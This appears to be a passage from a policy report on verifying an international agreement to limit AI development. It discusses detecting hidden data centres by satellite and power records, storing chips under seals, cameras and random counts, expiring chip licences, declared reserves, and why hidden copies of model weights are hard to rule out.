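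Utility records can also reveal activity, because most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, while a data center's use hardly changes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes electricity data as less sensitive than most intelligence, and therefore easier to share with international inspectors. But other facilities also use electricity steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines, and they cite an American government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

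An owner that generates its own electricity leaves no utility record, but the generators may be visible. Photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, while the company's permits covered 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Local opponents had commissioned such evidence without xAI's help. In a foreign country, the images would have to come from a satellite.

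### How small a site these methods can find

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how these signs change as a site shrinks. They rely mainly on cooling, because a building with less heat to remove has more ordinary equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling | Why it does or doesn't stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, and this site needs about 2,000 |
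| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same machines |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | The site fits in a 12-meter container, and 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

They conclude that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

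The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images into data centers and other buildings. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the sample size, which makes the perfect score for large sites hard to interpret. If the classifier found 10 out of 10 large sites, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. If it found 100 out of 100, the upper limit would be 3%.

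The four misses are also weak evidence for a size threshold. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can show that sites of a given size are detectable but can't establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may already be better at detecting small sites.

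They also don't report how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for data centers. In a search of a whole country, these errors could matter more than missed data centers. If a program examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 10,000 false leads to check.

The threshold is a level of power, so the number of H100-equivalents it represents depends on how efficient the chips are. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger data center, 10 megawatts supports only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, which Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts, it supports about 12,400. As chips improve, a site of the same size and appearance will hold more computing capacity, so a satellite threshold in an agreement would need regular adjustment.

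### What a survey of known sites adds

Epoch AI's survey of AI data centers has grown quickly since November 2025, the date of the 15% share given in the previous section and reported in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, the survey included 96 sites and covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

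Epoch AI's work shows how much a small group can locate from public sources, but not how much satellites could find alone. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or someone else's database, then checks satellite images. For example, its analysts read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, searched the county for cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found some sites by accident. While mapping Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers nearby.

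The Federation of American Scientists similarly considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because many of the buildings are too generic to recognize without a tip. This view and Clymer's result can both be right despite their apparent conflict, because recognizing a data center in an image of the right place is much easier than choosing where to look.

The missing 54% does not measure hidden capacity either, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and on ones that opened in 2024 or later. It warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. Its coverage is best in the United States, where local governments publish permits. In China, Epoch AI relies more on images and company statements, although these were enough to estimate Horinger's present capacity and to project that it will grow by about 75% by early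 2028.

Inspectors with access to confidential records should do much better. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project thinks the two governments in its scenario could locate 98.5% of existing chips. They would find most of these in giant data centers and trace the others through customer records. The remaining 1.5% would still be about 300,000 of today's chips.

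### When the owner is hiding the site

Clymer's classifier and Epoch AI's survey both concern data centers whose owners mostly had no reason to disguise them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner actively trying to conceal a site could hide one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They describe this part of their work as under-investigated.

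The difference greatly affects warning time. If satellites could reliably find every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents, a secret run of 10^26 operations on one site would take about 310 days, by the earlier formula. If a site with 100,000 can stay hidden, the run would take about 49 days. A party with stored weights needs no training run, so even small sites are useful to it.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) is the most detailed study of one kind of concealment: placing 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed in 75 to 100 sealed containers. Companies have already operated small data centers this way. Satellites would probably not detect the heat from a large one except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers, usually inside the other country's territorial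 sea, and any transformer hum they picked up could also come from a wind farm or an offshore platform.

Teague and colleagues think the project would be much easier to notice during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need. Commercial ships carry tracking transponders, so their locations are usually public. But if the owner laid the cables before monitoring began, or as part of ordinary commercial work, no distinguishing sign would remain.

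Teague and colleagues expect maintenance ships to reveal an underwater site that is training a large model. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have a fault every half hour. But the ships would reveal the site only after its chips were activated, because idle chips don't interrupt a training run. Teague and colleagues think underwater sites are unlikely, since a data center underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building would be cheaper to build and far easier to repair.

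As a remedy, they propose that states accept microphones and underwater drones near their coasts, and they argue that refusing would arouse strong suspicion. That seems doubtful for a country with submarines, which would have an obvious military reason to refuse.

An owner could also divide the chips among many small sites, if training on scattered hardware proves practical. If 100 sites each held 1,000 H100-equivalents, every site would be far below the 10-megawatt threshold. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that regulators must design their rules to detect such arrangements.

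Dividing the chips among more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If they have an independent 3% chance of finding each site, their chance of finding at least one of 100 is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. At 1% per site, it is about 63%. The chances are not independent, because sites with the same design and disguise will tend to escape detection together, but one discovery could also lead to the rest through shared suppliers and staff. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which promotes its own draft treaty, argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that a combination of methods makes it highly unlikely that such an operation would stay secret.

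### Warehouses and standby sites

None of these studies tested whether anyone can find a warehouse of unpowered chips. The Federation of American Scientists tells analysts searching for data centers that they can rule out a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas, because it is probably a warehouse. A building full of crated chips would fit that description, so analysts following this guidance would rule it out too.

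A standby site is a better target. It can't be activated quickly unless its power connection, of perhaps 100 megawatts, and the matching cooling are already in place, so most of the evidence of a well-prepared site is already visible from outside. Satellite images can show where a large number of chips could quickly be installed, though not whether any will arrive.

Ordinary factories are the main difficulty. The superintelligence treaty's drafters point out that public satellite images show the power lines of aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much electricity as a large data center. A search for large substations would therefore return many factories, any of which a government could take over. Scher and Thiergart suggest that cooling may distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. A factory without suitable cooling is only partly prepared to house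 AI chips, so analysts could watch it for new chillers instead of treating every smelter as a suspected data center.

Power records could also help identify an empty site kept on standby. A running data center typically averages 60 to 80% of its capacity, while a standby site might use 1 or 2% of a very large connection. Few businesses would pay for that much unused capacity for years. Some would have good reasons, such as a late delivery of chips or a factory closure, so the mismatch would justify asking questions but would not be evidence of a violation.

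These records are hard to obtain even in an open country. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that the United States has no public list of data centers waiting for power, and that developers often hide behind holding companies, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. An agreement could require grid operators to report every connection above a set size and name the real owner. That would reveal many standby sites before construction started, although it wouldn't cover sites that generate their own power.

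### From a satellite lead to an inspection

A visit can settle questions that images can't. The superintelligence treaty's drafters observe that it is immediately clear from inside whether a building is a data center. Inspectors can also open crates, so they can find chips that have no power. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites.

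The number of challenge inspections is limited because each one disrupts a business and may expose secrets. Satellite images and power records make these inspections practical by reducing the number of sites to inspect. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect satellite and aerial images to be especially useful when combined with such inspections.

Suppose a country has 2,000 industrial sites with large power connections, and one is a secret standby site. Image analysts have a 95% chance of flagging the secret site and a 5% chance of flagging each innocent one, which leaves about 100 false leads. Checking power records then clears 90% of those false leads, but has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing the secret site if it was flagged. Inspectors now have about 11 sites to visit, with a 76% chance (0.95 × 0.80) that the secret one is among them. Without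 the power records, that chance would be 95%, but they would need to visit about 100 sites. At seven inspections a year, the number the United States wanted in the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, 11 visits would take more than a year and a half.

This example assumes the two methods make mistakes independently. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same assumption when they recommend combining the methods because a disguised building may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. But a government that can disguise a building can also alter its own utility's records, so power records would be a weaker check on a state than on a company.

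Images remain useful after inspectors ask for access. An owner can't dismantle a 100-megawatt substation and its chillers in two days, but it could drive crates of chips away, as Iraq tried to do with its enrichment equipment in 1991. Analysts can use satellites to watch the gates until inspectors arrive. Radar satellites help because they work at night and through clouds. Analysts can compare radar images from repeated passes over the same place to calculate what has changed. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, has described this technique, called coherent change detection, for general readers. Comparing the images could show that heavy traffic had disturbed the ground near a loading area, but not what the trucks carried.

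Inspectors would also need to visit declared data centers, because satellites can't see inside them. Baker and colleagues suggest checking these buildings for hidden rooms with undeclared chips. A secret cluster in such a room would share the power supply and cooling of the declared one, so nothing would look unusual from above.

### Detection in the last weeks

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) defines an early warning as one that comes before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Whether satellites can provide one depends on which sign analysts notice first. The table assumes that a satellite photographs a known standby site once a week, that analysts need two weeks to confirm what they see, and that inspectors need another ten days to arrive. It uses the fast activation times given earlier and counts from the day servers begin to arrive.

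| First sign | Analysts confirm by | Inspectors arrive by | Run of 10^26 operations, complete on day 49 | Stored weights, in use on day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries, day 0 | Day 21 | Day 31 | 18 days before completion | 11 days too late |
| Heat, day 20 | Day 41 | Day 51 | 2 days too late | 31 days too late |

Heat therefore gives poor warning of a well-prepared violation, even though it is the clearest evidence that a site is running. It is more useful against longer training runs. If the same cluster had to train for 145 days, inspectors responding to the heat would arrive with nearly four months of training left.

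Inspectors who arrive too late to prevent the violation can still establish where the chips are and how many copies of a model those chips could run. Other governments could then demand a shutdown or act against the site. This helps only if the harm takes time, which is also true for any model discovered after training.

Of the delays in the table, an agreement could most easily shorten the two weeks for confirmation. Analysts need that time mainly because deliveries to a private building are normal. An agreement could require owners to declare large empty sites and announce server deliveries in advance, as the CFE treaty required for tanks leaving storage. Any unannounced delivery to a declared site would then justify an immediate request for access, and inspectors would arrive by day 17, three days before a party with stored weights could finish.

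## How chips in declared storage could be kept inactive

When an owner reports its spare chips, inspectors know where the chips are and only have to make sure that nobody moves them or switches them on. An agreement might need storage for chips above a cap, for chips whose use nobody can check, or for a reserve that each side keeps in case the agreement fails. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists shutting chips off among the usual elements of plans to halt AI development.

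No international agreement has yet placed AI chips in monitored storage. The evidence on how well such storage would work comes from nuclear inspections, draft treaties and a few equipment tests.

### A storage site, step by step

Suppose a country agrees to store the 100,000 H100-equivalents from the earlier example. It packs them, still mounted in servers, into 1,000 crates of about 100 chips each.

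A country would first register its chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would give it 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. The register would include the type, number and location of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and the country would have to update it at least every 90 days. Any transfer would need approval and 14 days' notice. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't remove chips from the register by calling them scrap.

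Inspectors would then tag each server and check that it contains the chips on the list. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an existing technology, platform attestation, that lets a chip prove electronically that it is, for example, a genuine Nvidia product. The chip needs power for this, so inspectors would test it on arrival before letting the owner pack it.

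Each packed crate would get a seal, a numbered device that nobody should be able to open and close again without leaving a trace. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. At 100 chips per crate, that many would cover 2.3 million chips, or about a tenth of the world's AI chips. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a crate, and with a simple seal, inspectors would discover the opening only at their next visit. They would therefore also want cameras or electronic seals that alert them immediately. The IAEA already collects encrypted data from more than 1,400 cameras, and cameras would work just as well in a chip warehouse.

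Inspectors could also monitor the exits of a chip store. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let inspectors do this at some missile plants, where they could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. Guards at a chip store would have to check every vehicle, because even a car can carry an eight-chip server. Emptying the whole store would still be conspicuous. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 chips would weigh about 1,600 tonnes and fill about 80 trucks carrying 20 tonnes each.

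The electricity supply matters most when chips stay in their racks. Scher and colleagues would let large data centers keep their chips in place, under private ownership. To keep some of those chips off, inspectors could disconnect and seal the cables that feed the racks, and meter the supply. This takes only ordinary electrical equipment, but it leaves the chips nearly ready to use. In the fast case calculated earlier, a party with a powered site and stored weights needs 20 days, 19 of them for installation. If the chips never left their racks, it would need about a day after restoring the power. An agreement meant to provide warning should therefore put inactive chips in a building without a large power connection, far from any standby site.

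Monitoring gives useful warning when the chips are stored in crates. If others learn within a day that someone has opened the store, they have 19 days before a party with a powered site and stored weights finishes activation. They have 48 days if the party must first train a model with 10^26 operations. Satellite analysts in the earlier example needed 21 days just to confirm that servers were arriving at a standby site. A government could also end the monitoring openly, as Iran did with its centrifuges, but others would then know that activation might have started.

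### How many crates to open

Cameras fail and seals break by accident, so inspectors would also open some crates and count the chips. If *D* of *N* crates are wrong and inspectors open *n* at random, the probability that they find at least one wrong crate is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* crates from *a*. The fraction is the chance that all the opened crates happen to be good ones. When only a few crates are wrong, *P* is close to 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*, which is easier to calculate.

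If 10 of 1,000 crates are wrong, inspectors who open 100 at random have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. They would have to open about 260 to raise that chance to 95%. Whether 65% is good enough depends on what the missing chips could do. The table combines the formula with the earlier estimate of conversion time, assuming that every wrong crate is empty.

| Missing chips | Wrong crates | Chance of detection, 10 opened | Chance of detection, 100 opened | Time to complete a run of 10^26 operations |
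|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 10% | About 80 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 65% | About 8 years |
| 10,000 | 100 | 65% | Over 99% | 310 days |
| 41,000 | 410 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 91 days |

A theft large enough for a quick training run is therefore easy to find, even if inspectors open only ten crates. Smaller thefts are harder to find in any one count, but training on fewer chips takes longer, which gives inspectors time for more counts. If inspectors checked a fresh sample of 100 crates every three months, the chance that they would miss all ten crates with missing chips in three counts in a row would be about 4%.

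Counting offers little protection against the loss of a single crate. Its 100 chips would need decades for the training run, but they could be running six copies of a stored trillion-weight model within weeks. To prevent that, inspectors would need a working seal on every crate and constant camera coverage.

The formula also assumes that inspectors choose the crates themselves at the last moment and can recognize a crate with missing or fake chips. They would have to count the chips inside and power up a few to confirm that they are genuine.

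### Licenses that run out

Designers could also make chips that stop working without a current license. When such a chip starts, it generates a random number, which the owner sends to a licensing body. The body signs the number together with a limit on use, such as a number of operations, and sends it back. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its hardware, runs until it reaches the limit, and then stops. An old license won't restart it, because the random number is different each time. This is called offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection, since the owner can carry the messages on a memory stick.

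Stored chips would have no current license, so stealing them would not be enough to use them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of what such controls could achieve, notes that the licensing body can withhold permission from chips diverted to an unauthorized country. For chips in use, the license has to expire in less time than the forbidden job would take. A stock of 100,000 chips can finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days, so a 30-day license renewed just before a breakout would not prevent the run.

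Scher and colleagues include remote deactivation among the possible tools and would give control of it to an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. Proactive decisions by this council require consensus, so either country could probably block an order to deactivate its own chips. An expiring license would avoid this problem if renewal required both countries to agree, because a deadlock would leave the chips off. But during an unrelated dispute, each country could then threaten not to renew licenses for chips that the other's hospitals or banks need. The risk is smaller for stored chips, which nobody depends on from day to day.

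Licensing that could resist a capable state is not available yet. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand a state trying to cheat undetected would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready in months. They knew of no significant progress since then. They hope that technicians could retrofit existing chips in another one or two years if inspectors were already tracking them. Otherwise the wait would be longer, because new hardware takes years to design and even longer to replace what is already in use, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. The first declared reserves would therefore have to depend on seals, cameras and guards.

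| Part of the system | What it can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Register with serial numbers | Which chips should be there | Companies keep such records, but no international register exists |
| Platform attestation | That a powered chip is genuine | Available on some current chips |
| Seals, cameras and random counts | That crates are closed and full | Routine at nuclear sites, untried on AI chips under a treaty |
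| Gate checks | That no chips have left | Used for missiles |
| Disconnected cables and power meters | That chips in racks are off | Ordinary equipment |
| Expiring licenses | That stolen chips won't run | Not ready for use against a capable state |
| Workload monitoring | What running chips are doing | Some components exist, but complete systems are still designs |

### Why "off" is easier to prove than "harmless"

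A chip without power cannot compute, whatever software its owner has loaded. Inspectors only need to confirm that it is present and disconnected, which they can do without seeing code, customer data or model weights. Running chips are harder to check because permitted and forbidden work can look much the same from outside.

Distinguishing training from inference is the easier part. Training with current methods requires much more communication between chips than inference does, so Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the chips with slow cables that would allow inference but not large-scale training. Inspectors could also ask the operator to declare its work, then rerun some of it to check whether the results match.

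It is much harder to show that an existing model isn't doing something dangerous, such as research that would lead to a more powerful one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running an automated classifier on every user prompt, every use of a software tool and every answer. This would give high confidence only if it covered nearly all the relevant clusters, because inference needs relatively few chips. Customers might object to a treaty organization's software reading everything they write.

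Less intrusive measurements, such as power draw, reveal less about what a chip is doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and concluded that power measurements alone put only a weak upper limit on how much undeclared computation a running machine could have done. Using a power meter to check that a chip is off is much simpler, because any sustained power use is suspicious.

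Better methods are in development. Confidential computing can already prove to an outsider what code is running in a protected part of a chip. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sketches a verification system that rival states could add to existing data centers while protecting users' privacy. The paper is a draft, and its working-paper version says critics should look for weaknesses in the written design before anyone attacks the system in a laboratory.

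Scher and colleagues use storage as the fallback when inspectors can't establish that chips are doing only permitted work. The owner then has to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. The rule is technically sound but expensive. By the earlier estimate, a 100-megawatt data center with recent chips would lose nearly $200 million in revenue a month, or about $2.4 billion a year. Owners would therefore press inspectors to accept monitoring methods before anyone had tested them properly.

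### Three designs

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, describes verifying AI through its hardware either by controlling where chips go or by changing how they work. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues mainly takes the first approach. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a little below the scale of leading models in mid-2025, but let people keep using existing models. Chip production could continue under monitoring, but the executive council could cap it to prevent a party from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that could stay unmonitored, would need about two years to reach the training limit.

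The deadline for moving chips into declared facilities could also vary with the size of the data center. Scher and colleagues give the example of ten days for data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those with more than 10,000. This would let inspectors begin with the sites that are easiest to find, but would also give states more time to hide smaller ones.

Plan A is the agreement at the center of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries keep developing AI, but more slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten, chipmakers would deliver only to licensed customers, and both governments would take part in the audits.

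The number of chips would keep growing under Plan A, so if the deal collapsed, both sides could race with far more computing power than before. Plan A therefore tries to make the growth reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, says that chips added after the deal would be destroyed if it broke down, for example with kill switches controlled by the rival. In the scenario, the United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. Neither could defend its data centers against the other, so each would expect to destroy its own chips rather than let the rival capture them.

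Both sides would then fall back on "cold storage", reserves of a size agreed in advance. The reserves would be smaller than the stocks built up under the deal and would reflect the balance of power before the deal. A member of the AI Futures Project suggests that they could also include less efficient but safer models, and chips that can run only those models.

The third design changes the chips themselves. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday propose a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years or more. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which can run approved models but are impractical for training. Some could have a particular model's weights built into their circuits. As production of the new chips increased, owners would phase out their older, training-capable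 ones. In an English version published by the Indian newspaper Mint, they suggest that researchers might still use some training chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

Fithian argues in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that large violations would be hard to disguise. He estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. He also says that a few governments could control the supply of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think halting production altogether is feasible because so few plants make the chips.

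A large reserve of inference-only chips could still add to what a state's existing models can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained with less computation can sometimes match a frontier model if it uses more computation at inference, for instance by trying a problem many times or reasoning for longer. Another hardware limit would restrict how fast chips can communicate outside an approved group. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, chips with such a limit built in don't exist yet, and training methods that need less communication are improving quickly.

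| Design | Chips that keep running | Chips that stay off | If the agreement collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Declared chips doing permitted work | Chips whose use inspectors can't verify | Both sides still have their existing chips |
| Plan A | A growing stock, including chips for approved training | Agreed reserves | Both sides destroy the newer chips and return to the reserves |
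| Hardwired pause | Inference-only chips, with older chips under monitoring at first | Older chips, if owners store them instead of destroying them | Training can resume with whatever older chips remain |

These differences affect how dangerous a storage site is. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues or Plan A, a government that wanted to break out could begin with chips already running, so crated chips that take weeks to install would add little at first. Late in a hardwired pause, the crates might hold most of the country's training-capable chips, so such a pause would need either very strict storage rules or verified destruction of the chips.

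### Whether a declared reserve steadies a deal

Supporters of a declared reserve argue that it gives governments less reason to hide one. A state that fears the collapse of an agreement will want chips in reserve, but if it can keep 100,000 openly, it may not think a secret warehouse is worth the risk of discovery. Plan A also uses reserves to discourage fighting over data centers during a collapse. Each side knows what it will have left, and trying to capture the newer chips gains nothing if their owner destroys them first.

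A reserve would also let an honest party respond to cheating. The AI Futures Project thinks China could divert roughly 0.5% of world capacity, and an American reserve of 2% would be four times as large.

The argument against reserves is that they shorten breakout time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need ten years or more to rebuild what it needed for a dangerous project. With chips available, it could move quickly and leave others little time to intervene. They still prefer to keep the chips because existing AI models are useful, and they think strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. The usefulness of existing models is a reason to let chips run, but stored chips don't provide that benefit, so keeping them has to be justified as insurance.

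The danger from a given reserve also depends on when the pause begins. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that existing models speed up the development of their successors. If a pause starts after models have become more capable, a violator therefore has less work left to do. The same 100,000 chips would be more dangerous in a pause that began in 2028 than in one that began in 2026.

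How likely a deal is to collapse matters to both sides of this argument. The AI Futures Project estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down, or getting significantly worse in some way, within its first ten years. One member estimates about a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes Plan A or comes close enough to force the other parties to abandon it. These figures are a few people's judgments about an agreement that has never existed, and no record of similar agreements supports them.

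If the 50% estimate is even roughly right, negotiators have to plan for the possibility that a reserve will be used. A constant risk of about 7% a year adds up to about 50% over ten years. If the reserves were used, their size would determine how a renewed race begins, which is a reason to keep them small.

The stability of equal reserves depends heavily on monitoring, because the sooner a rival detects a breakout, the less a country gains by going first. Suppose two countries each have 100,000 stored chips and a standby site, and each needs 49 days to install the chips and finish a run of 10^26 operations. One breaks out, and the other starts its own run as soon as it notices. The second country finishes at most one day after the first if a seal reports the opening within a day, but 21 days after if satellite analysts take 21 days to detect the breakout.

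Equal numbers of chips would not be enough. If the second country had no standby site, it would need 152 days even in the fast case, and would finish 104 days after the first despite noticing within a day. An agreement on reserves should therefore also cover power, buildings and distance from storage, so that both countries need about the same time to activate their chips. Requiring both to store their chips far from any suitable site would give them more time to negotiate.

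### What inspectors learn about an owner's plans

Governments would have to reveal their activation times to make them equal, which raises the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. If any inspection good enough to reassure one side reveals too much about the other, no agreement is possible, even when both would prefer one. Daley explains that the problem is worst when outside monitoring isn't enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen together. Harack and colleagues also treat the tradeoff between transparency and security as a basic challenge for AI agreements.

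In some ways, a storage site exposes less than a running data center. Inspectors see no customer data, algorithms or military software, and each check should find that nothing has changed. Daley warns that at a working site, even summary reports could show when a laboratory runs its experiments, and outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing is.

A rival that knows the number of crates, the type of chips and the distance to a powered site can calculate how fast a country could mobilize its computing power. If it knows the location, it also knows where to attack. Scher and colleagues consider this vulnerability an advantage of concentrating chips in a few places, because a state that expects others to disable its chips has less reason to break out. A government that wanted its reserve to survive an attack would see the same vulnerability as a reason to refuse inspection.

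Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Equipment and procedures should separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. At a storage site, for example, inspectors might report only that all seals are intact and the count is correct.

Random sampling could work in a similar way. Suppose a country stores 1,000 crates in 1,000 small depots. It gives inspectors an encrypted record of each location, which it can't change later, and reveals only the 100 locations they pick. If ten crates are wrong, inspectors still have about a 65% chance of finding at least one, and 900 locations stay secret. But after 12 independent counts, they would have seen about 72% of the depots (1 − 0.9^12), unless the country moved the crates. Daley wants a technical body to test what information such mechanisms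 reveal when inspectors use them repeatedly or combine the results with other information.

The evidence that such filtering works is still thin. Daley cites research that measured and reduced the information disclosed in six narrow verification tasks, but says this doesn't show that a whole system could resist a hostile state. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes the related criticism that even with technical monitoring, Plan A would require governments to trust the original declarations, the equipment and the inspectors, and to believe that the other side won't use inspections to gather intelligence. He adds that, by the plan's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet.

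Daley also recommends that governments test equipment together before they negotiate limits. An international group of seismologists did this for detecting nuclear tests, and negotiators later used its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The group took about 20 years, so the rounds of testing for AI would need to be much shorter. Seals, cameras and random counts would be sensible to test first, because two governments could try them on a few hundred obsolete chips without exposing anything important.

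Other proposals accept that rivals will learn a great deal. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a plan to give American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to leading AI companies and let them read the companies' internal messages, code and records of chip use. Most of the monitoring could rely on systems the companies already have, so it could start sooner than a plan that depends on new hardware.

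Plan A would make public the methods used in frontier training, while keeping model weights and data centers that serve customers private. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary of the plan, report that about 99% of relevant computing capacity is in large data centers that owners could declare, and that verification might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new one. Publishing training methods would help inspectors account for declared chips, but it would also make any chips they missed more useful to their owner. A member of the AI Futures Project estimates that covert projects could use about 38% of overall progress in AI capabilities under this degree of openness, compared with about 7% if governments kept the methods as secret as possible. These estimates are also judgments.

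## Why hidden copies of model weights are harder to find

A chip can be in only one place at a time. Registers, seals and random counts all depend on this, because a chip moved to a secret site is missing from the warehouse. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so inspectors who return later find nothing missing.

| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | Weights of a trillion-weight model |
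|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1,600 tonnes in eight-chip servers, or 80 truckloads | One terabyte, which fits on a portable drive |
| Cost of a second set | At least $1.5 billion | About €18 of disk space |
| Time to move | Days by truck, then about 19 days to install | About 13 minutes on a 10-gigabit link |
| Traces | Sales, shipping and customs records, then heat and power use | Log entries on computers that the owner controls |
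| Proof of destruction | Inspectors watch the chips being crushed and cross off their serial numbers | Inspectors can clear one device, but not rule out a copy on another |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the price of a 28-terabyte hard drive as about €500. The drive can hold 28 copies, so storing each one costs about €18.

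Inspectors can check for hidden centrifuges or chips with a material balance, which subtracts the items they can account for from the number that factories have produced. This doesn't work for model weights, because any computer with enough free storage can produce another copy. If inspectors find three copies and the owner deletes them all, the inspectors still can't calculate how many remain, because they don't know how many were made. Even if they search the right drive, they may not be able to tell that it holds a model, because an encrypted model looks like any other encrypted data.

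Much of the research on protecting model weights is about theft, where the owner wants to prevent copying. Under an agreement, the owner may be the one hiding a copy, and many safeguards against theft are then unreliable because the owner controls them.

### Proofs of erasure

An owner might offer to delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors. Ordinary deletion often just marks the space on a drive as free, so inspectors would want better evidence. One option is a proof of secure erasure, which *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes as a procedure that convinces a distant checker that a device has erased all its memory.

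In the simplest version, the checker sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold. Random data can't be compressed, so the device can store all of it only by overwriting everything else. The checker then asks for randomly chosen pieces. If a one-terabyte drive secretly keeps 10 gigabytes of the old file, it has to discard 1% of the random data. Each request then has a 1% chance of hitting the missing part, so 500 requests would expose the cheating with a probability of 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%.

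*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several other protocols. One erases the full memory and has a formal security proof, while another needs less computation but erases only a small fraction of it.

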